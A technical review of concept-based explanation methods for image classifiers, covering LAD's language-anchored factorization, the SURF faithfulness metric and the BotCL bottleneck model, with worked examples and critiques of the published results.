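A language model, gpt-4o-mini, generates 25 phrases of two or three words for each class. It is prompted to describe visible parts, textures, shapes, surroundings or actions without using the class name. CLIP ranks the phrases by their similarity to the average of up to 100 images of the class, and the program drops near-duplicates. These steps choose the vocabulary without using the classifier.

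CLIP then scores every phrase at every position of a grid, usually 7 by 7, using the red circles described earlier. The scores form a table S, with one row per image position and one column per phrase. If Ā is the table of the classifier's activations at the same positions, LAD solves

min ½ ‖Ā − SWᵀ‖², with W ≥ 0.

This is CRAFT's objective with the concept scores S held fixed, so LAD learns only the directions W. The problem is now convex, so a solver that runs for long enough reaches the lowest possible error from any starting point. Fixing S also removes the ambiguity of ordinary factorizations, because replacing S with SR would change CLIP's scores. There is a single best W as long as no phrase's scores are a linear combination of the other phrases' scores.

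To explain a new image, LAD keeps W but no longer uses CLIP. It finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the image's own activations, again by least squares. Take two phrases for "cat", three positions and an encoder with two activations:

| Position | Activations | CLIP's scores for "pointy ears" and "whiskers" | Re-estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.33 and 0 |
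| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 1 |

The best non-negative directions are (3, 0) for "pointy ears" and (0, 2) for "whiskers". CLIP scored the ears equally at positions 1 and 3, but the re-estimated score is twice as high at position 1 because the classifier's first activation is twice as high there.

Akash and colleagues emphasize that fitting W takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. These times exclude preparation, which takes about 15 seconds for the phrases and 6 for CLIP's scores.

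### What happens when the scores are learned

The central ablation replaces the fixed scores with learned ones, which turns LAD into ordinary non-negative matrix factorization of the same activations. Akash and colleagues ran it on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34 and 25 concepts per class. Accuracy on the reconstructed activations stayed at 1.000. C-Ins fell slightly, from 0.973 to 0.942, but C-Del fell much further, from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language anchor steers the directions "toward classifier-meaningful structure" that a purely data-driven factorization misses.

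Their own comparison with earlier methods makes this reading doubtful:

| Method | Rows of the activation table | Concept scores | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | averaged crops | learned, with a fidelity term | 0.939 |
| LAD | grid positions | fixed by CLIP | 0.902 |
| CRAFT | averaged crops | learned | 0.808 |
| ICE | grid positions | learned | 0.545 |
| LAD without the anchor | grid positions | learned | 0.507 |

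FACE and CRAFT use no language, yet both score far above 0.507. Removing the anchor brings LAD close to ICE, the weakest method in the comparison, because both factorize the activations at individual grid positions. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. The ablation shows that fixed CLIP scores improve on ICE, but CRAFT achieves much of the same improvement without any words.

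The low C-Del also doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the learned components. Under FACE's formulas, a C-Ins of 0.942 corresponds to reaching full accuracy after inserting about two concepts, and a C-Del of 0.507 corresponds to losing it only at about the thirteenth deletion. The leading components are nearly sufficient for the decision, but so are the components that remain after the leading ones are deleted. A classifier that can recognize a guitar by any one of its neck, body or strings would produce this pattern, and an explanation that listed all three would be accurate. The drop that Akash and colleagues describe as a collapse in faithfulness may largely reflect evidence spread over more components.

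Fixing S could concentrate the evidence in a few phrases for reasons unrelated to what the phrases mean. Learned scores can differ freely from position to position, so the factorization can give the neck and the strings separate components. CLIP's raw similarities usually fall in a narrow range, perhaps 0.2 to 0.3, whatever the phrase and the position. Unless the program stretches that range first, SWᵀ has to be similar at every position, so its best fit is close to the class's average activation. If a few phrases account for most of that average, deleting them removes the evidence for the class.

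The starting values could have the same effect. LAD starts W from NNDSVD, as FACE does, and the first direction, usually close to the average activation, goes to whichever phrase is first in the list. In a convex problem the starting point eventually stops mattering, but when the phrases' scores are nearly proportional to one another, gradient descent separates their directions very slowly. The clinical experiments described below stopped after 150 or 250 steps. Shuffling the order of the phrases would show whether the starting point still matters by then.

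### More phrases, hardly any better reconstruction

Akash and colleagues also varied the number of phrases, r, on the same 500 classes. The last column below shows which deletion would make accuracy disappear if it were all lost in a single step, calculated from C-Del as (r + 1)(1 − C-Del).

| Phrases | Reconstruction error | C-Ins (maximum) | C-Del (maximum) | Accuracy lost at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
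| 10 | 1.477 | 0.941 (0.950) | 0.860 (0.909) | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1.483 | 0.973 (0.980) | 0.902 (0.962) | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.543 | 0.985 (0.990) | 0.953 (0.980) | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.382 | 0.992 (0.995) | 0.956 (0.990) | 4.4 |

Akash and colleagues report that C-Del and C-Ins both improve steadily with the number of phrases. But the maximum possible score also rises, and C-Ins stays just below it. Losing the class takes the fewest deletions with ten phrases and the most with 100. Bhusal and colleagues found a similar rise for FACE up to 25 concepts, but the maximum C-Del also rises over that range, from 0.833 with five concepts to 0.962 with 25.

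The reconstruction error is more informative. It falls by only 6% when the number of phrases grows from 10 to 100, and it rises at some point in between. If CLIP's scores followed the same visual details as the classifier's activations, the 90 additional phrases should have explained much more of the variation between positions. The error would change this little if the reconstruction mostly reproduced the class average, but the result doesn't prove that it does.

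A control with meaningless scores could settle whether the gain depends on the content of the phrases. An experimenter could give guitars the phrases for tench, or keep the right phrases and shuffle their scores among positions. If C-Del stayed near 0.9, the gain would come from fixing S, whatever its values, and if it fell towards 0.5, the content would matter. Some studies of concept bottleneck models include random-word controls, but Akash and colleagues report none for LAD. Their ablation therefore supports the claim that the anchor changes the directions, but not that language makes them more faithful.

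They offer further evidence that the classifier determines which phrases remain. Across 50 images, the concept scores are fairly uniform before fitting, when they come from CLIP, and much more spread out afterwards. However, re-estimated scores have to follow the activations whatever W contains, so shuffled phrases could produce the same spread.

### When reconstruction is enough to preserve predictions

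LAD has no fidelity term because Akash and colleagues rely on reconstruction to preserve the predictions. This is compatible with FACE's argument that reconstruction alone cannot guarantee that the predictions are preserved, since it can still usually preserve them.

Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for networks that average over positions before a linear head. Let ū be the reconstruction's error, the original activations minus the rebuilt ones, averaged over the positions of an image. The score of class k then changes by exactly −w_k · ū, where w_k is the head's weight vector for that class. If class k originally beats a rival j by a margin m, it still wins when

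(w_k − w_j) · ū < m.

In the earlier example, zebra scores 1 higher than horse and the difference between their weight vectors is (20, 0), so an average error shorter than 0.05 cannot put horse ahead.

The reported error is a poor guide to this condition because it squares the error at each position before averaging. Suppose an image has four positions, and the errors in the first activation are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The mean squared error for that activation is 1, but ū is zero and the prediction doesn't change. If the error is 0.1 at all four positions, the mean squared error is 0.01, but the prediction changes from zebra to horse. LAD can therefore have a reconstruction error of 1.48 and perfect accuracy, since getting each image's average activation roughly right is enough if the class wins by a comfortable margin.

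The class can still change when the margin is small or the error falls in a direction that the head weights heavily. It did change for most of CRAFT's reconstructed trains. Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 2 to 5% when the classifier ran on reconstructions with 30 or more concepts. A reconstruction can also keep the winning class but change the probabilities. FACE's KL term aims to preserve all the probabilities, and LAD's accuracy of 1.000 does not measure whether they are preserved.

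A fidelity term in the objective is no guarantee either, as results on other networks show:

| Network | LAD C-Del | CRAFT C-Del | FACE C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-8GF | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.951 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.914 | 0.867 | 0.952 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.961 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.946 | 0.804 | 0.781 |

On MobileNetV3-Large, FACE's reconstructions kept only 85.6% of the predictions, while LAD's kept 99.9%. The formula above doesn't apply to this network because its head contains a non-linear layer. Akash and colleagues suggest that the scores fixed by language stabilize the factorization on compact networks where learned factors don't converge reliably. The accuracy figures account for most of the gap in C-Del, since they limit C-Del to about 0.81 for CRAFT and about 0.82 for FACE, and CRAFT nearly reaches its limit.

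### Retinas and skin lesions

The strongest deletion result for LAD comes from photographs of the retina. Akash and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network to recognize four diseases and normal eyes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the five classes) was 0.755. The language model proposed disease-specific phrases such as "bright exudate flecks" and "drusen-like structures", and BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, located them. Averaged over the diseases, C-Del was 0.954 for LAD, 0.863 for FACE, 0.850 for CRAFT and 0.455 for ICE. C-Ins was 0.980 for all four methods, the maximum for 25 concepts.

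Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lead to the small, localized signs of these diseases, which they say fit named anatomical concepts well. But the scores are so high that the explanations look odd. The maximum C-Ins means that the leading phrase, one of 25, restores the right class alone, and a C-Del of 0.954 means that deleting this phrase loses the class in at least 80% of cases. It seems more likely that the leading direction contains the general activation pattern for the disease, and that its phrase describes only part of that pattern, although a network could in principle diagnose diabetic retinopathy from a single sign.

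A second medical test, of a ConvNeXt-Small network on photographs of skin lesions, gave much lower scores. LAD still had the best C-Del, at 0.418, compared with 0.366 for CRAFT and 0.254 for FACE. Most of its concepts appeared around the edge of the lesion and on the surrounding skin. For moles, "skin irregularity" and "irregular shape" formed a ring around an inactive centre, although Akash and colleagues note that dermatologists give most weight to the interior. They acknowledge this as a limitation and argue that deleting the concepts has little effect because it leaves the evidence in the interior intact.

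That explanation doesn't fit FACE's deletion test, in which the experimenter rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts only. Evidence that no concept represents is absent from the start, so it can't sustain the prediction. LAD's reconstructions reached an accuracy of 1.000 on the lesions, so the 25 directions together contained enough evidence for the class. Redundancy is a better explanation, because the leading concept is sufficient alone, yet the model keeps predicting the class until about the fifteenth deletion on average.

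The scores are even less informative for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and collect information for the decision in a separate class token. Akash and colleagues applied LAD to the patches of one such network, ViT-B/16, and left the class token unchanged. Accuracy and C-Ins were both 0.98, and C-Del was 0.02. The same three numbers would result if the patches had no effect and the class token alone gave the right answer 98% of the time, although Akash and colleagues take the first two as evidence of a good reconstruction. The concept maps were also diffuse, with the one for "large ears" covering an elephant's whole head.

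### Whether the phrases fit

Since deletion scores ignore names, the evidence for alignment has to come from the maps. These can look convincing on convolutional networks, where the map for "maple neck" highlights the neck in different pictures of electric guitars. FACE's leading component lacked this consistency. But some phrases could not pass such a check because they don't describe anything visible. The list for crocodiles includes "cold blooded", despite the instruction to propose visible properties, and on the transformer its map highlighted the surrounding rock and water.

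LAD fixes the link between phrase and image region only while it learns W. When it re-estimates the scores, it doesn't constrain them to stay close to CLIP's, and in the cat example the two sets of scores already disagree about position 3. If the scores drifted far enough, a concept would keep its phrase as a label but no longer match it. Comparing the re-estimated scores with CLIP's on new images would measure this drift. Even perfect agreement would only show that the concepts match CLIP, which can itself be wrong about where things are.

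The fixed vocabulary can also hide what the classifier relies on. Suppose the retinal classifier had learned to recognize one disease from the dark border that a particular camera leaves around its pictures. The language model, given only the name of the disease, would propose textbook signs and not a camera border. LAD would still have to rebuild the activations that the border causes, using only the directions it has, such as "vascular dilation". The explanation would then give a plausible medical reason for a decision based on the camera, and its C-Del could still be excellent. With an unnamed component from CRAFT or FACE, a doctor could at least look at the pictures and notice the border.

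Akash and colleagues report no test in which doctors or laypeople judged the phrases. Zhang and colleagues had already devised a suitable test for ICE. They showed participants the highlighted regions for a concept, asked for a one- or two-word description, and measured how well their descriptions agreed. For LAD, researchers could ask the same question with the phrase hidden and count how often the answers match the phrase.

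## Checking the faithfulness tests themselves: SURF

The evidence that FACE and LAD are faithful comes mostly from deleting concepts and recording how far accuracy falls. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja argue that such tests do not measure faithfulness properly. They propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which measures how closely outputs calculated from the explanation alone match the classifier's own. None of the seven discovery methods they tested is faithful by this measure.

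They also complain that almost every new method came with its own test, and nobody had compared these tests with each other. ACE's test deleted a concept by painting its pixels grey, the test for a later method called MCD filled the region with plausible content, and CRAFT's test set the concept score to zero.

### What can go wrong in a deletion test

Deleting a concept should remove all of it and leave everything else alone. Research on pixel maps has found that the usual replacement values, such as zero, guarantee neither, and Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same is true inside the network. Suppose two concepts overlap, with "stripes" in the direction (1, 1) and "legs" in the direction (0, 1). An image with one unit of each has activations (1, 2), and deleting the stripes leaves (0, 1). The factorization still gives one unit of legs, but the second activation, the only one that "legs" contributes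 to, has halved. Averaging the output over realistic values of the deleted concept would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation and requires a good model of how concepts vary together.

Deleting a concept can also produce activations that no real image would produce. A strongly non-linear network may behave unpredictably on these, so accuracy may fall because the activations are unrealistic rather than because the concept is important. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2020 attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanation did not show its dependence on an undesirable feature.

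*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarizes several repairs that researchers have tried for tests that delete pixels. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. ROAD instead fills in the missing pixels, because the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. The video study adds a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen items. This control would also be easy to run on concepts.

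Unrealistic activations are less of a problem just before a linear head, where CRAFT, FACE and LAD work. If a concept has score u and direction d, deleting it changes the score of class k by exactly −u(w_k · d), whatever the other activations are. For the zebra classifier whose score is 20a₁ + a₂, removing one unit of a₁ lowers the score by 20 points whether a₂ is 5 or 500. The objection depends on non-linearity, so it is weakest at the final layer, the only layer Kumar and Ahuja study.

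The problem remains because accuracy depends on which class scores highest. After several deletions, that starts to depend mainly on the constants the head adds to each class score. If every activation were zero, the head would predict the same class for every image. The later steps of a deletion curve therefore test the classifier in a state it never reaches in use. Some methods produce less realistic activations even before anything is deleted. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues scored how far reconstructed activations lay from the nearest real ones. On ResNet-50, the score was 0.36 for principal component analysis, which can produce negative values where the network never does, and 0.29 for NMF.

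Deletion tests are easier to defend when they compare different rankings of the same concepts. *FaCT* (2025) compares several importance measures on one set of concepts from one layer, so differences in the number of concepts, or in how evenly they share the evidence, cannot affect the result. In early layers, it also repeats the test while leaving a few always-active concepts in place. A similar control for FACE would show how much of its C-Del comes from a leading concept that resembles the average activation.

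### Completeness and its learned network

A surrogate test leaves the activations alone. It uses a function s, the surrogate, to turn the explanation E(x) of an image x into class scores, and compares them with the classifier's own scores f(x):

error = average over images of d( f(x), s(E(x)) ),

where d is some measure of distance. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if s reproduces f(x) for every possible input.

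The best-known earlier test of this kind comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They score each concept at each image patch by the dot product of the patch's activations and the concept's direction, and set small values to zero. A two-layer network g with 500 hidden units then learns to turn the concept scores back into activations, which go through the rest of the classifier. The completeness of a set of concepts is

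η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing).

For a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing is right half the time, so the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness among the concepts, with a measure called ConceptSHAP. For m concepts, concept i receives

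sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. This is the average increase in completeness when concept i joins, taken over every order in which one could add the concepts. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Either concept alone leaves one guessing, so its completeness is 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP gives each 0.5. TCAV's measure, based on the slope of the output, might miss both.

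Completeness can also serve as a training objective, much like FACE's fidelity term. In a synthetic test, images contained up to 15 shapes, but only five affected the labels. Participants named the shape they saw in each concept's example patches. They identified all five relevant shapes from the concepts of Yeh and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.75 for k-means clustering and 3.0 for ACE. As expected, removing the completeness objective made the concepts much less complete. The user study did not include that version, so it did not test whether the objective helped people recognize the shapes.

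Kumar and Ahuja object to using the completeness score as a test of faithfulness because the network g stands between the explanation and the output. On ResNet-50, g has about a million parameters, and a person who sees the concepts "grass" and "oval head" cannot do its calculation, so the explanation leaves g unexplained. The test also ignores the importance scores shown to the user, and it checks only whether the top class is correct. It can therefore miss changes like those in an example from Bhusal and colleagues, where reconstructions by CRAFT and ICE kept the class "English springer" but considerably changed the other probabilities.

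Using a learned network also makes completeness measure the wrong thing. With as many random directions as there are activations, and all their scores kept, g could recover the activations exactly, so the random concepts would be fully complete. Completeness therefore measures how much information the scores contain about the output, whether or not the classifier organizes it the same way.

ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts without a learned network, passes them through the classifier's head, and checks the true class's score and which class scores highest. It also does not use the importance scores.

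### SURF in formulas

Without its added constant, a linear head gives class i the score

w_i · h = ‖w_i‖ · ( h · w_i/‖w_i‖ ),

where h is the image's activations and w_i the class's weights. Kumar and Ahuja treat this as an explanation with one concept per class, whose direction is w_i/‖w_i‖ and whose importance is ‖w_i‖. The SURF surrogate has the same form but uses the concepts from the explanation:

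ŷ_i = b_i + Σ_k α_ik · u_ik.

Here u_ik is the image's score on the k-th concept for class i, α_ik is that concept's importance, and b_i is the constant from the original head. Nothing in the surrogate is learned. Two measures compare its outputs ŷ with the classifier's scores y. For C classes,

SURF_MAE = average over images of (1/C) Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|,

SURF_EMD = average over images of ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|,

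where p and p̂ are the class probabilities. SURF_EMD runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1.

For example, a classifier might have two classes, zebra and horse, and two concepts, stripes and mane, which score 1 and 2 on a particular image. The head computes 2 · stripes + 1 · mane for zebra and 1.5 · mane for horse. The explanation has the right importances for zebra but gives mane an importance of 0.5 instead of 1.5 for horse.

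| | Zebra score | Horse score | Zebra probability | Horse probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Surrogate | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

SURF_MAE is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and SURF_EMD is ½(0.22 + 0.22) = 0.22. A test that compared only the zebra score and the winning class would show no error, although the explanation does not show how close the image came to being classified as a horse.

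Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because probabilities mostly reflect the leading class, while the raw scores have no fixed scale. But SURF_MAE can penalize harmless differences. If the surrogate scored zebra 6 and horse 5, the probabilities would be exactly right, but SURF_MAE would be 2.

### Random concepts should score worse

To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose order of faithfulness is known in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs with about 100 classes. The perfect explanation takes its directions and importances from the head. A second explanation keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third also makes the directions random. A sound test should find more error at each step. These are averages over ten runs, with agreement on the top class in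 brackets:

| Test | SURF_EMD, perfect | SURF_EMD, random importances | SURF_EMD, all random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, cross-entropy training | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| Completeness, L1 training | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) |
| ICE's test | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

Only SURF puts the three explanations in the right order. The completeness test with cross-entropy training, the version closest to the original, does worst, rating the entirely random explanation far better than the perfect one.

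Part of that failure comes from how the network was trained. With 2,048 activations and about 100 classes, some mapping would almost certainly reproduce every class score from the perfect explanation, so 9.0% means that training did not find it. Kumar and Ahuja also changed the test by giving the network one class's concepts at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the concepts together. The result is still a good reason to distrust a score that depends on how well a second network trains.

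ICE's test detects random directions but not random importances, because it never uses the importances. Any test that ignores them must fail the step that randomizes them. This step therefore checks whether a test uses the importances, a requirement that SURF's designers had already built into their method, so it cannot independently confirm that the requirement is right.

The random importances may also fail mainly because they are too small. They left the true class's score wrong by 83% of its value on average, which would happen if the real importances were around 3, since the random ones average 0.5. Shrinking all the scores makes the probabilities nearly equal, which would explain why SURF_EMD is close to its value for a random explanation even though the top class is right 97.5% of the time. Shuffling the real importances among the classes would preserve their scale, but if they are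 all close to 3, the shuffle might hardly change the SURF scores.

### Seven discovery methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to existing methods, with five concepts per class. CDISCO uses the singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to find the relevant image regions. The comparison also includes a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The results for Caltech-101 were:

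| Method | SURF_MAE | SURF_EMD | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Even the best method misplaces about a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja again found large errors on two other networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The SAE still had the lowest SURF_EMD, at 0.567 and 0.226 respectively, but it matched the classifier's top class for only 62% and 72% of images. In a test on faces, its age estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network's were wrong by 5.14 years.

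ICE has a lower SURF_EMD than CRAFT on all three object classifiers, which reverses their order in the deletion tests. CRAFT's concepts aren't necessarily worse, because SURF multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results. CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and weren't designed for that sum. In the earlier example, four concepts added 7.5 points to a class score, but their Sobol indices sum to 1. If each concept score is 1, the surrogate gives the class 1 point instead of 7.5, even though the concepts and their order are exactly right. CRAFT's SURF_EMD of 0.878 is close to that of the fully random explanation, yet CRAFT identifies the top class for nine images in ten.

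The signs are also a problem. On the CelebA faces, where a network predicts whether each attribute is present, CRAFT's surrogate was right only 19.6% of the time, far worse than random guessing. CRAFT's concept scores and Sobol indices are never negative, so apart from the effect of the head's constants, its surrogate can only predict "present". If that explains the 19.6%, always predicting "absent" would be right about 80% of the time. ICE's 76.1%, which Kumar and Ahuja consider well above chance, would then be worse than this constant prediction, while the SAE's 81.9% would be barely better and MCD's 96.6% much better.

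MCD had an advantage here. Kumar and Ahuja set its importances to w_i · d, the head's actual weight on each direction d, and HU-MCD follows the same framework. CRAFT's directions could have the same weights, and the surrogate would then be

Σ_k (w_i · d_k) u_k = w_i · Σ_k u_k d_k,

which is the reconstruction passed through the head, as in ICE's test. For NMF and a linear head, then, the reconstruction test that Kumar and Ahuja reject as too complex is also just a weighted sum of concept scores. It differs from SURF in taking its weights from the head and not from the importances that the user sees. A benchmark that reported both versions would separate poor concepts from poorly scaled importances.

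Kumar and Ahuja give other reasons for the large errors. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using images of that class alone, but SURF also applies those concepts to every other class. Tench concepts may describe a picture of a church badly and still give it a high tench score. This may not matter to someone asking why a picture was classified as a tench, but someone asking why the tench score was higher than all the others needs the scores for those classes too. MCD also captures more of the activations because it uses several directions per concept, although a user who sees "five concepts" may not realize how many numbers they involve.

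As concepts were added, the scores of MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or became worse on at least one measure. Badly scaled importances could again be the cause for CRAFT, since Sobol indices for a nearly additive output sum to about 1 however many concepts there are.

The benchmark included neither FACE nor LAD. FACE uses CRAFT's Sobol indices, so it would probably score poorly on SURF for the same reason, however good its directions are. Its KL term does cover all the class probabilities, as Kumar and Ahuja require. FACE's reconstructions moved 27 percentage points of probability between classes, which corresponds to a SURF_EMD of 0.27. That figure ignores the importances, so it can't be compared with the scores in the table.

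### What matching outputs can miss

The perfect explanation in the random-concept check shows that an explanation can score perfectly on SURF and still tell a user little. Its concept for "zebra" is the head's own zebra direction, so the explanation is only that the image looks like a zebra because it scores highly for zebra. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF needs a separate test of whether people can understand the concepts.

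Like FACE's fidelity term, SURF cannot distinguish between concept sets that give the same outputs, such as sets A and B in the earlier example. A linear surrogate also cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts". A linear head cannot compute that rule from the two concepts either, so an earlier layer must compute it and pass on the result as a separate direction. SURF could confirm that the head uses this direction, but not how the network produced it. Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work.

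High average agreement can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared regression networks, which predict numbers instead of classes, with linear surrogates. Some surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but did not reproduce its accuracy gains over a simpler model. Several predicted the data less well than linear models trained on it directly. These experiments concern predictive performance, not internal computation, but a low average SURF error could similarly hide large errors on the few images where the classifier does something unusual.

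If two concepts always occur together in the test images, comparing outputs on those images can't show which one the classifier uses. Suppose every zebra in the test set has stripes and a mane in equal amounts. The head computes 2 · stripes, but the explanation lists only the mane, with an importance of 2. The outputs agree perfectly, so SURF measures no error. For a zebra with a mane but no visible stripes, however, the classifier's score would be 0 and the surrogate's would be 2. If no such image is available, an experimenter has to change the two concepts separately inside the network, for example by deleting the stripes and leaving the mane in place.

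## Learning concepts together with the classifier: BotCL

The gap that SURF measures disappears if the classifier calculates its class scores from the concept scores. Concept bottleneck models do this, but the standard version needs images with concept labels. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that needs only images and their classes. This model, the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), finds a fixed number of concepts while it learns to classify.

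### Self-explaining networks, the forerunner

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already built unlabelled concepts into a classifier. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes the score of a class as

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where h_i(x) is the image's score on concept i and θ_i(x) is that concept's relevance to the class. For a handwritten 7, a "diagonal stroke" concept with a score of 0.8 and a relevance of 3 would add 2.4.

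Neural networks compute both the concept scores and the relevances from the image, so the relevance network could do all the classifying. In the extreme case, every concept score is always 1 and θ(x) is an ordinary, unexplained classifier. A stability loss discourages this by penalizing the difference between how the output changes when the image changes slightly and how it would change if the relevances stayed fixed. If the concept scores never changed, any change in the output would be penalized. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.1% without the stability loss to 98.7% at its strongest setting.

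SENN also has a decoder, which must rebuild the image from the concept scores, and a sparsity penalty, which favours using few concepts per image. A person interprets each concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that these concepts can be only loosely tied to the output. They altered a picture of a 9, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, until its concept scores resembled those of a 2. SENN still classified it as a 9, and the relevances hardly changed, so much of the decision probably depends on the relevances. The attack also worked on a network with fixed weights, which classifies digits by their distances from 15 learned prototypes. An altered 2 kept its label although its nearest prototype was a 0.

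### How BotCL scores a concept

For each of k concepts, BotCL learns a vector, the concept's prototype. It compares the prototype with the encoder's activations at every grid position, after small networks have transformed both, and gives each position an attention value a_m between 0 and 1. The concept score is

t = tanh(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

which is near 0 if the concept is nowhere in the image and approaches 1 as more positions match it. One position with full attention gives 0.76, and three give 0.995. A single linear layer W then computes the class scores as Wt. Its weights are the same for every image, unlike SENN's relevances, and it has no other input.

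The attention map is part of this calculation, so it shows exactly which grid positions produced the score. It shows less exactly which parts of the image contributed, because BotCL adds a code for location to the activations, and in a deep network the activations at one position depend on a wide area around it. A map that highlights a bird's beak may partly reflect what is next to the beak.

### What each loss term is meant to prevent

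Training minimizes the sum of five terms, with these default weights:

L = L_class + 0.1 L_self + 0.01 L_consistent + 0.05 L_distinct + 0.1 L_binary.

The classification loss, L_class, prevents BotCL from learning concepts that are useless for the task. If it were the only loss, BotCL could learn any scores from which a linear layer can predict the class.

L_self comes in two versions. The reconstruction loss, taken from SENN, asks a decoder to redraw the image from the k scores, so that the concepts cannot ignore most of what is in the picture. This is feasible for MNIST, where a 7 nearly always has its corner in the same place. It is hopeless for photographs, in which a bird can be anywhere, so Wang and colleagues replace it there with a contrastive loss. They rescale the scores to t̂ = 2t − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, and compare pairs of images. The loss for a pair is

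−log σ(t̂ · t̂′) for the same class, and −log(1 − σ(t̂ · t̂′)) for different classes,

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. (A further factor corrects for unequal numbers of the two kinds of pair.) With four concepts and scores of exactly 0 or 1, two images of the same class cost 0.02 if all their scores agree and 0.13 if one differs. Two images of different classes cost 4.02 if all scores agree and 0.69 if half do.

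Wang and colleagues call this self-supervision, but they note that it uses the same class labels as the classification loss. It encourages each class to have its own pattern of concept scores, which can conflict with reporting which concepts are visible. When leaves hide a bird's feet, the score for "feet" should drop, but the loss then increases because the photograph's scores differ from those of others of the same species.

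The consistency loss discourages a concept from responding to beaks in some images and branches in others. For every image in which a concept is active, BotCL takes an attention-weighted average of the activations, and the loss is lower when these averages are similar. The distinctness loss penalizes similarity between different concepts, which might otherwise all respond to the bird's head. L_binary pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, so that users can read them as "absent" or "present". The penalty is 1 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.04 for a score of 0.9.

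None of the five terms is an alignment loss, since none refers to words or concept labels. Even the consistency loss measures similarity only in the encoder's activations, and two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person.

### Accuracy and concept quality respond to different terms

The choice between the two versions of L_self greatly affects accuracy. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, the ImageNet column covers 200 classes, and the artificial images follow the shapes test by Yeh and colleagues, in which only five shapes affect the labels.

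| Model | CUB | ImageNet | MNIST | Artificial shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

With the contrastive loss, BotCL slightly outperforms the ordinary classifier on photographs, although accuracy declines beyond 200 classes.

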